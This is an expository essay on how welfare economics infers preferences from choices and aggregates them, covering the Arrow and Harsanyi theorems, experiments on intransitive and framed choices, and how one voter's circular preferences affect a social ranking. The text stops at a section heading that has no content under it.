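# Inconsistent preferences, social welfare, and learning human values from choices

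## How economists infer welfare from choices and add it up

Welfare economics compares states of society, such as two tax systems or two uses of public land, by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists usually treat each person as the judge of their own good and infer that judgement from the person's choices. They describe the choices by a ranking, turn the ranking into numbers, and combine everyone's rankings or numbers into a single ranking for society. This method assumes that each person's choices are consistent. Often they are not, and then the economist may have no ranking to start from. Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they build systems that infer what people value from their behaviour.

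A small example illustrates the whole procedure. A village with three residents, Ann, Ben and Carla, owns an empty plot and can build one thing on it: a park, a library or a swimming pool.

### From choices to a preference

Suppose an observer can watch Ann choose from every possible menu of three options: the park, the library and the pool. She picks the park over the library, the library over the pool, and the park over the pool. When all three are available, she picks the park. The observer records that she ranks the park first, the library second and the pool third. Economists call a preference that an observer ascribes to a person based on their choices a revealed preference. If Ann would accept either of two options, the observer records indifference.

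A relation of this kind counts as a ranking if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. Transitivity restricts behaviour, but completeness hardly does. Schenone (2023) notes in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that the revealed relation is always complete, because the person always chooses something. A resident who has no idea how to compare a park with a library still picks one, and the record looks just like a preference.

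The usual test of whether a person's choices are consistent is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she chooses x from a menu that also contains y, the axiom requires that she never choose y from another menu containing x, unless x is also acceptable to her there. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen showed that a person's choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking explains all of them, meaning that she takes whatever ranks highest on each menu.

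The classic violation comes from a story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare orders chicken, but orders steak tartare when frogs' legs are also on the menu. No single ranking of the dishes explains both orders. The diner may still be sensible, because a restaurant that serves frogs' legs can probably be trusted to prepare raw beef.

Schenone shows that the axiom combines two requirements that can fail separately: a person's preferences must form a ranking, and they must explain the person's choices. A shopper's choices between pairs of fruits may form a consistent ranking, with apples first and dates last, yet the same shopper will take either apples or dates from the full basket. The ranking then doesn't explain the choices. A traveller may prefer Amsterdam to Brussels but be indifferent between Brussels and Korea and between Korea and Amsterdam. This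 traveller never chooses a destination when a preferred one is available, so the preferences explain the choices, but they are not transitive and therefore don't form a ranking. From here on, preferences are called *coherent* when they are complete, transitive and the same in every context, so that one ranking explains all of a person's choices.

### From a preference to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as large. Every coherent preference over finitely many options has a utility function. One way to build it is to assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. For Ann, the park gets 3, the library 2 and the pool 1. An incoherent preference has no utility function. If Ann picked the park over the library, the library over the pool and the pool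 over the park, no three numbers could satisfy u(park) > u(library) > u(pool) > u(park).

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 indicate only the order of Ann's preferences. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent her choices equally well, as would any others that rank the park first, the library second and the pool last. This kind of utility is called *ordinal*. It gives no meaning to the claim that Ann likes the park much more than the library.

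Economists use choices under risk to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose Ann can have the library for certain, or a lottery that yields the park with probability p and the pool otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is above 0.8, the library when p is below 0.8, and is indifferent when p is exactly 0.8. If we set the park's utility at 1 and the pool's at 0, the library's utility is 0.8. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure gives consistent answers. The person's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, small changes in probability must not cause jumps in those preferences, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion must not change which of the two she prefers. If her preferences meet these conditions, she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities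 weighted by their probabilities.

Utilities of this kind are *cardinal*. An observer may move the zero and change the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but may not stretch one part of the scale more than another. For Ann, the step from pool to library is four times the step from library to park on every permissible scale. Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether those steps also measure how much better off she would be.

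### From individuals to society

Ben ranks the library first, then the pool, then the park. Carla ranks the pool first, then the park, then the library.

The least controversial way to compare outcomes for all three residents is the Pareto criterion, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is a Pareto optimum if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. If all three residents would rather have anything than an empty plot, then building something is a Pareto improvement on leaving the plot empty. But the criterion does not rank the park, library and pool against each other. All three are Pareto optima, since any move from one to another makes somebody worse off.

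Even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning.

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns individual preferences or utilities into one ranking for society. Economists use the term for two different kinds of rule. Arrow's rules use only individuals' rankings of the options. Majority voting on each pair of options is the obvious candidate, but in the village it fails to produce a ranking. Ann and Carla outvote Ben for the park over the library, Ann and Ben outvote Carla for the library over the pool, and Ben and Carla outvote Ann for the pool over the park. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 can happen.

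Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule would do better. He wanted a rule that

- works for any combination of individual rankings;
- always produces a complete and transitive social ranking;
- places x above y whenever everybody does (the weak form of the Pareto criterion);
- compares x with y only on the basis of how people rank those two;
- has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences society always adopts.

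Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the theorem assumes each individual's preferences are complete and transitive, which Arrow regarded as part of what makes a preference rational.

The alternative is to add up utilities. With ordinal numbers this is hopeless. If everyone scores their options 3, 2 and 1, each project in the village totals 6. Give Ann's park 100 instead of 3, which changes nothing about her ranking, and the park wins easily. Cardinal numbers look more promising. Suppose that choices between lotteries give these utilities, with each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0:

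| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The library wins. But Carla's scale has no natural unit. If we double all her numbers, they fit her choices exactly as well as before, but the totals become 1.8 for the park, 1.8 for the library and 2.3 for the pool, so the pool wins. We can't tell from Carla's choices how a unit on her scale compares with a unit on Ann's. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless, so he worked only with rankings. Sen later proved that the impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities, unless their units can be compared between people. If they can, the sum of utilities satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities.

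John Harsanyi came at the sum from another side in 1955. Suppose that every individual, and also the official who ranks outcomes for society, has preferences over lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose too that the official is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is. Then, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result, the official's utility v must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

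v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

If the official also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive. This is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. It does not fix the size of the weights, so the village could not use it to decide whether to count Carla's numbers once or twice.

Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately if the official departs slightly from unanimous preferences. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) lets the official go against a unanimous preference by a utility difference of at most ε, and the official's utility then lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. Nascimento still assumes that individuals have complete and transitive preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*,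 relax completeness for both individuals and society. Each preference then corresponds to a set of utility functions, and society has a set of aggregation rules instead of Harsanyi's single rule.

Sen doubted that any of this had much to do with welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers predict choices between lotteries, and nobody has to treat them as measures of how well a person's life goes. The economist John Weymark added that the form of the sum depends on a convention. Cubing each utility preserves every ranking, but the official's preferences then no longer take the form of a weighted sum of the new numbers.

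Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a theorem. They imagine an observer who already has welfare numbers for each person that agree with that person's ranking, and who ranks outcomes without risk by the sum of those numbers. If this observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, then, given some continuity and enough diversity among people, the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This seems a good answer for anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions, though some critics do not. The theorem does not help with a person whose choices fit no utility function.

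### Conflict between people and conflict within one person

Two difficulties are easy to confuse here. One is conflict between people, which Arrow studied. Each resident of the village knows what he or she wants. Ann's best option is the park, Ben's is the library, and Carla's is the pool. The difficulty arises only when somebody tries to combine their preferences.

Conflict within one person is a different problem from conflict between people. Ann might pick the park over the library on Monday and the library over the park on Tuesday, or her choices might run in a circle. The observer then has trouble even before considering Ben and Carla. Arrow's framework does not cover such a person, although its first condition is called "unrestricted domain". Three options allow 27 complete relations, since each of the three pairs can be ranked either way or tied. Arrow's rules have to handle only the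 13 that are transitive. The other 14, including both strict cycles, lie outside the theorem.

The known ways around Arrow's result do not carry over either. One is to compare utilities between people, but this requires each person to have a utility function. Another is to look for situations where people's rankings resemble one another, which requires each person to have a ranking. For example, if the options lie on a line, like tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting yields no cycles. What happens to the social ranking when one member of the group has no ranking is a separate problem, and the rest of the theory depends on it more than textbooks suggest.

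### Two readings of revealed preference

Economists have never fully agreed on what a revealed preference is. On one reading, Ann has aims, her life goes better when she achieves them, and an observer can infer them from her choices. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, associates this view with Sen, who held in 1973 that the revealed preference approach rests on choices revealing underlying preferences. On the other reading, "Ann prefers the park" only summarizes what Ann picks. Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in the 1930s, wanted a theory of the consumer free of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He did not explicitly address welfare in that work. Ian Little did in 1949, and defended the idea that choice itself could be the standard for welfare.

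With coherent choices the two readings yield the same ranking, so an economist can often work without choosing between them. But they differ on whether coherent choices can fail to reveal welfare. Bernheim gives the case of someone who must either split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He always splits it, to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else imposed the unequal division, because he would then have the money without the guilt. Offering him the chance to hand over the decision would not reveal this, since handing it over would make him responsible again. His choices are coherent but don't show which outcome is better for him. This is a serious gap in the evidence on the first reading, but not on the second, under which there is nothing behind the choices to find.

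Coherent choices do not show that a person has aims. Bernheim cites work by Michael Mandler, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti on people who choose by going through a checklist. These people's choices satisfy the weak axiom, and an observer can describe them as maximising a utility function, even though they are only following the checklist.

Anyone who adopts the second reading still has to explain why a mere summary of choices should guide policy. Little offered two answers. One is that people are, on the whole, likely to be happier the more they can have what they would choose. The other is that it is good for people to have what they would choose, whether or not it makes them happier. The first answer makes well-being the goal again and treats choice as a proxy for it, perhaps the best one available. The second, which Bernheim links to libertarians such as Robert Nozick, makes self-determination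 the goal.

Philosophers of science have a related debate about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are mental phenomena as real as the unobservable entities of physics, and that treating them as just another way of describing behaviour fits scientific practice badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends an essentially behavioural view but concedes that the theorist needs some facts about the person's mind to say what the options are.

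The diner example shows why that concession matters. If the options are described as "chicken" and "steak tartare", the two orders contradict each other. If they are described as "steak tartare from an unknown kitchen" and "steak tartare from a good one", the contradiction disappears, but the observer has to assume that the diner holds a belief about the kitchens. Someone who reads choices as evidence will readily make that assumption and then ask what the diner wanted. For someone who takes choices as the standard, the diner's choices do not rank chicken against steak unless there are grounds for redescribing the options or setting aside one of the orders.

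## Experiments on how consistent people's choices are

The diner's two orders conflict under one description of the dishes but not under another. Even when everyone agrees on the description, one person's choices can conflict for several reasons. Ann may click the wrong button, which is a random error. What she wants may change from one day to the next. She may respond to a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation, such as wording, timing or a default, that affects her choice but is not part of the options. Or her preferences may run in a circle even at a single moment and in a single frame, which is a true cycle.

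Each of these causes a different problem for an economist who wants to assign Ann a utility function. Random errors scatter around one ranking, which an observer can recover after seeing enough repetitions. If Ann's wants change, her ranking differs from one day to the next. If she responds to frames, she may have one ranking per frame, and her choices do not show which ranking reflects what is good for her. A true cycle leaves her with no ranking. Psychologists and economists have looked for all four and have found them hard to tell apart.

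### Cycles, or preferences that change

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the higher payoff. He expected the same people to notice the large difference in probability between a and e and take e. Anyone who chooses this way violates transitivity.

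Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of five gambles, a to e, 20 times. Nobody answered the same way every time, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. One student took a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but took a over e in only 15%. Six of the eight violated transitivity in this sense, five of them to a statistically significant degree. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

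Tversky picked these eight for their tendency to cycle, so their results don't show how common cycles are. Among 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the same gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps in probability.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that these were cycles. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and just as often picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. By Tversky's count she has a cycle. But she always picks whichever place is nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her rankings on the three days have the same structure as those of Ann, Ben and Carla in the village,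 so counting majorities over her days creates a cycle, as voting did there.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Suppose a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking may vary. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z, so she must choose x over z at least as often as the first two rankings coincide. If P(x,y) is the proportion of times she chooses x over y, it follows that

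P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person with proportions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. For Tversky's student, gambles a, d and e give 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit of 1. But each proportion is based on only 20 choices, and the excess is about one standard error. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as a test at the 5% level gives false alarms.

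This weakens Tversky's case considerably, but it doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences cycled in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half would choose 50–50 on every pair, and so would pass the test. A person who passes may also lack coherent preferences, because coherence requires one ranking that stays the same.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give better evidence for cycles than Tversky's. They built lotteries on the same principle as these three, each with three equally likely prizes: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. If each is drawn separately, the first beats the second with probability 5/9, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. A person who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna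 report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice, even after they allow for explanations that combine transitive preferences with randomness. Other researchers have looked for the cycles that particular theories predict and mostly not found them. *Risky decision making* cautions that people might still violate transitivity by using different decision rules for different pairs. True cycles probably exist, but experimenters have mostly had to design options specially to produce them.

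### Arbitrary prices and other frames

The evidence that choices depend on frames is easier to interpret, because the experimenter controls the frame. In the best-known experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), business students looked at wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. They said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the highest price they would pay. The class had 55 students, according to Ariely's account in *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand* (HuffPost).

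The digits are effectively random, so they carry no information about wine. But *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students whose numbers fell in the bottom fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the top fifth offered $27.91. Psychologists call a starting number that pulls later judgements towards it an anchor.

After people valued one good, the prices they gave for others tended to be in sensible proportion to that first value, which is the "coherent" part of the title. An economist who watched only these later choices would see people pay more for better goods and might infer a stable preference. Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers truly prefer.

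Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments in 2012 and found little anchoring in the prices people put on everyday goods. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noise, and got a much smaller effect. The threefold gap in wine prices is therefore a poor guide to how much anchors usually matter.

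A change of layout can matter more. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered people in Bonn two lotteries that each paid €30 with probability 20%. The first also paid €9 with probability 42%, while the second paid €9 with probability 38%, so anyone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities has no reason to take the second. One group saw a table of what each lottery would pay in each event, and another saw the same information as a list. Across both groups, 52% took the worse lottery at least once in two problems of this type. A third group of 112 people saw just the prizes in increasing order with their probabilities, and none of them ever took the worse lottery.

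As with the diner, whether this counts as framing depends on how we describe the options. The first two layouts also show which prizes the two lotteries pay in the same event. Someone considering the better lottery may see that it pays nothing in one event where the other pays €30, and may want to avoid the regret of having chosen it. For that person, the layouts describe different options.

### How close choices come to a utility function

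Tversky chose students who seemed likely to cycle, and Ariely and colleagues tested one marketing class. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used a panel of Dutch households to study how close people in general come to maximising a utility function. Silverman (2015), a member of the team, puts the number of participants at about 1,200. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red account, and chance decided which account paid out. The computer varied how many red tokens a participant could gain by giving up a blue one.

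The test for consistency is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. Suppose a person's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that she prefers bundle x to bundle y. She must then never pick y when she could have had x for less than her whole budget. Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function explains them, provided that the person can always be made better off. (Without the proviso, a function that gave every bundle the same number would explain anything.)

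A single slip can violate the axiom, so Choi and colleagues measured how serious the violations were with Afriat's index. Suppose a participant can afford up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones, or any mixture in between, and picks 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can afford up to 50 blue or 100 red, and picks 40 blue and 20 red. In each round she could have bought the other bundle with 80% of her budget, so each choice reveals a strict preference that the other contradicts. If we shrink both budgets to 80%, she can only just afford the bundle she passed up, and the contradiction disappears, so her index is 0.8. A person with no violations scores 1.

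The average score was about 0.88, so shrinking the budgets by about 12% would remove an average participant's contradictions. Scores varied a good deal within every social group. Choi and colleagues found that men, younger people and better-educated people tended to be more consistent. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and family structure. This correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier.

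A high score means only that a person's choices agree with one another. Someone who put every token in the blue account would score a perfect 1, even if a blue token cost twice as much as a red one in some rounds. The index also can't detect the effect of a frame that stays the same in all 25 rounds, so students who priced wine by their social security numbers could have scored well on it.

Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise. Herweg and colleagues asked their 112 participants two questions twice in exactly the same form, and 27% changed at least one answer. But someone who is nearly indifferent between the options may also change their answer without making a mistake, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which of these happened.

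### Do people want to repair their choices?

Suppose Ann learns that she has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. She may see a mistake and fix it, or she may stand by all three choices. When the statistician Leonard Savage discovered that he had violated one of his own axioms, he changed his choice and said he had "corrected an error". If most people react like Savage, economists have some reason to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and look for the preferences behind them.

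Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, put the question to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They began by asking what rules the participants wanted their choices to follow. The six rules of interest were:

- transitivity;
- consistency, or choosing the same way whenever the same pair comes up;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the diner violated: whoever picks p from p, q and r must also pick p from p and q;
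- dominance, or taking the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum;
- independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing lotteries;
- branch independence, or not changing one's choice when the part that two lotteries share is replaced by something else.

A participant could make each choice herself or let the computer apply a rule for her. If she adopted transitivity, for instance, and chose A over B and B over C, the computer would pick A over C for her. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". Only about 10% adopted these opposite rules.

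The participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many of them taken from earlier experiments that had produced violations. Participants who had adopted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every conflict between a rule she had adopted and her lottery choices. She could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. Real money depended on her answer. This table shows the percentage of conflicts in which people chose each option.

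| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

In the remaining cases, people both dropped the rule and changed their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. When people broke one of the opposite rules after adopting it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in only 20% of cases and dropped it in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim that all are. They suspect that some people who did nothing were tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts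 to review, people did nothing about 33% of the first conflicts and 65% of the last.

Their own online follow-up, which had 500 participants and covered only independence, was less encouraging. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. People who revise their choices to fit either rule may just be complying with whichever rule they are shown.

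Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data separately for each rule, allowing for correlation between one person's answers. People revised their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. We can conclude little about the consistency rule, because there were only seven conflicts with its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The average participant who had adopted and broken the rule repaired 21% of the violations, against 7% for the opposite rule, so the effect is real, but people in this sample left most of their violations unrepaired.

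The difference between the rules matters for welfare economics. A preference ranking requires transitivity and consistency across menus, and there is some evidence that people want to correct their violations of these rules. The cardinal utilities that Harsanyi added up also require independence, which people seem much less attached to. Bayle and colleagues point out that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, and that two large recent experiments found the same.

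Herweg and colleagues think Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules. Next to absurd opposites, any sensible rule looks attractive, and nothing in the experiment suggested why a person might want to break one. They give this example, in which a single random draw settles what all three lotteries pay:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
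| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Given three lotteries, A, B and C, a person who dreads regret may choose B over A to avoid getting €5 when B would have paid €14, C over B to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a true cycle, and she can give a reason for each one. In 1991, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 100 people lotteries like these with smaller stakes, and 21 of them chose in this cycle. If everyone had tossed a coin for each choice, we would expect about 12 to do so.

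In their experiment with 237 participants, Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. All participants could revise any of their decisions, whether or not they had adopted a rule or broken it. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either definition, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

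Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had already adopted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 75% to 45% for consistency. Their word "intentional" may also be too strong, because it covers people who never cared for the rule, broke it and changed nothing, which they could do out of boredom as easily as conviction. It seems that many people want to be transitive and will fix a violation when they see it, but that at least a sizeable minority will not.

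People who sincerely want to make their choices consistent may not yet have a consistent ranking, so economists may be unable to infer one from their revisions. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) treat the choices people make after reconsidering as better evidence of what they prefer, and Nielsen and Rehbeck make the same assumption. But a person can break a cycle among three lotteries by reversing any one of the three choices, and each reversal gives a different ranking. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to study which way people revised, or whether they would revise the same way a week later.

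## Three voters, one with circular preferences: why no single social ranking follows

To add up utilities, an economist needs exactly one utility function for each person. No utility function can represent circular preferences, while someone whose ranking changes with how the options are described has several. In both cases, people's choices don't determine a single ranking for society, but the reasons and possible remedies differ.

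### No utility function

No utility function can represent circular preferences, as Ann's circle of park, library and pool showed. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the counting method from the village gives every option a 2, one for itself and one for the option it beats. But equal numbers represent indifference, and this person prefers one option to the other in every pair.

An economist could still count the voter with circular preferences as indifferent and let the other two voters decide. The economist could also break the circle by discarding one of her three preferences, but her choices give no reason to discard one rather than another. No utility function fits all three preferences, and discarding each one leaves a different ranking, so there are three candidates for her utility function.

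### Several utility functions

Suppose that Ann has a well-defined utility function in each of two frames, while Ben has the same one in both. Suppose also that utilities are comparable between people and between frames, so the problem with Carla's scale in the village does not arise.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, first frame | 3 | 1 |
| Ann, second frame | 1 | 2 |
| Ben, both frames | 1 | 2 |
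| Sum, first frame | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, second frame | 2 | 4 |

The sum favours x in the first frame and y in the second. We can't tell from Ann's choices which frame to use.

If we average Ann's utilities across the two frames, the social ranking depends on how we weight the frames. Let the first frame have weight w and the second 1 − w. Ann's utility for x exceeds her utility for y by 2 in the first frame and by −1 in the second, so her average difference is 3w − 1. Ben's difference is −1, so the total is 3w − 2. Society therefore prefers x if w is above 2/3 and y if it is below. Equal weights favour y, but they need a justification. Weighting each frame by how often Ann meets it would let the people who design forms and shop displays set the weights.

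With n people and k frames each, there are up to kⁿ candidate sums, since any frame for Ann can be combined with any frame for Ben. Thirty people with two frames each can give more than a billion. There are fewer if some frames produce the same utilities, or if everybody always faces the same frame.

Many of these sums may produce the same ranking. To check whether they all rank x and y the same way, we can add up each person's smallest value of u(x) − u(y), then do the same with the largest values. If both totals are positive, x wins in every combination, and if both are negative, y does. For Ann and Ben the totals are −2 and 1, so the ranking depends on Ann's frame. If Ben valued y at 4, the totals would be −4 and −1, and y would win whatever frame Ann was in. So one person's inconsistency affects the social ranking only when it is large enough to outweigh the balance of everyone else's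 preferences.

### When Carol repairs her circle

Majority voting needs only each voter's preference between each pair of options, not a utility function, so even a person with circular preferences can vote. In *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem*, Miller and Rachmilevitch (2012) ask what happens to a vote when such a voter's preferences become more coherent.

Alice ranks x first, then y, then z. Bob ranks z first, then x, then y. Carol's preferences are circular, since she prefers x to z, z to y, and y to x. Alice and Bob prefer x to y, Bob and Carol prefer z to y, and Alice and Carol prefer x to z. The majority therefore ranks x first, z second and y third, which is transitive.

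Carol then notices that her preferences are circular and fixes them. She still prefers y to x but now places z between them, so her ranking is y, z, x. This change makes the majority's preferences circular, because the majority now prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Carol reversed two of her preferences here, although reversing one would have been enough. The table below shows what the majority would prefer if she reversed only one, for each preference she could reverse.

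| What Carol does | Her ranking | Majority's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Circular | x, z, y |
| Reverses y over x | x, z, y | x, z, y |
| Reverses z over y | y, x, z | x, y, z |
| Reverses x over z | z, y, x | z, x, y |
| Reverses z over y and x over z | y, z, x | Circular |

Each of the smallest changes that would make Carol's preferences consistent produces a different social ranking, though none makes the majority's preferences circular. An economist who "corrects" Carol's preferences on her behalf is therefore also choosing society's ranking.

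In a larger group, changing one person's preference between two options can make the majority's preferences circular. Suppose two people rank z, y, x, a third ranks x, z, y, and a fourth ranks y, x, z. A fifth prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The majority ranks z first, y second, and x third, with every vote 3 to 2. If the fifth person switches to preferring x to z and nothing else changes, the majority prefers x to z, z to y, and y to x.

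### The behavioural Arrow theorem

Majority voting can make a group's preferences less coherent when its members' preferences become more coherent. Miller and Rachmilevitch prove that the same is true of any other rule that meets the rest of Arrow's conditions.

The theorem uses a measure that compares how rational two preference relations are. It works with any measure that ranks every relation as at least as rational as itself and every transitive relation as strictly more rational than every intransitive one. The simplest such measure only separates transitive from intransitive preferences.

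The new condition, *monotonicity*, requires that if each person's new preferences are at least as rational as their old ones, society's new preference must be at least as rational as its old one. Majority voting violates this condition when Carol repairs her circular preferences, because the majority preference becomes less rational even though hers become more rational and Alice's and Bob's stay the same.

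The theorem covers rules for two or more people and three or more options that accept every combination of complete preferences, including the intransitive ones Arrow left out. Miller and Rachmilevitch show that no such rule satisfies monotonicity together with three of Arrow's conditions: weak Pareto, no dictator, and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the rule to compare two options only by how people rank those two.

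Unlike Arrow, they don't require society's preference to be transitive. But the proof uses Carol's repair in reverse to show that monotonicity brings back much of that requirement.

Suppose a group K can get x ranked above y even when everybody else prefers y to x. Suppose also that the members of K rank x first, y second and z third, while everybody else prefers y to x and has some coherent ranking. Society's preference over these three options must then be transitive. To see why, first suppose that everybody outside K instead has circular preferences, with y over x, x over z and z over y. K still gets x above y, since nobody's preference between those two has changed. Everybody now prefers x to z, so weak Pareto puts x above z. With x above both other options, society's preference is transitive however it compares y with z. Restoring the outsiders' coherent rankings makes them more rational,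 so monotonicity requires society's preference to stay transitive.

The rest follows Arrow's argument. Suppose everybody prefers y to z. Then society prefers x to y because of K and y to z because everybody does, so by transitivity it prefers x to z, whatever the people outside K think about that pair. K's power therefore extends to a second pair, and similar steps extend it to all pairs. Miller and Rachmilevitch then show that if a group with this power has more than one member, some smaller group has it too. The group of all people has this power by weak Pareto, so shrinking it repeatedly leaves one person, a dictator.

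The theorem is about rules that must handle every possible combination of preferences, and it shows that no such rule can meet all four conditions. It does not rule out ranking x, y and z in a particular case. An official can always write down a ranking, and majority voting produced one in the first version of the example.

### Which condition to give up

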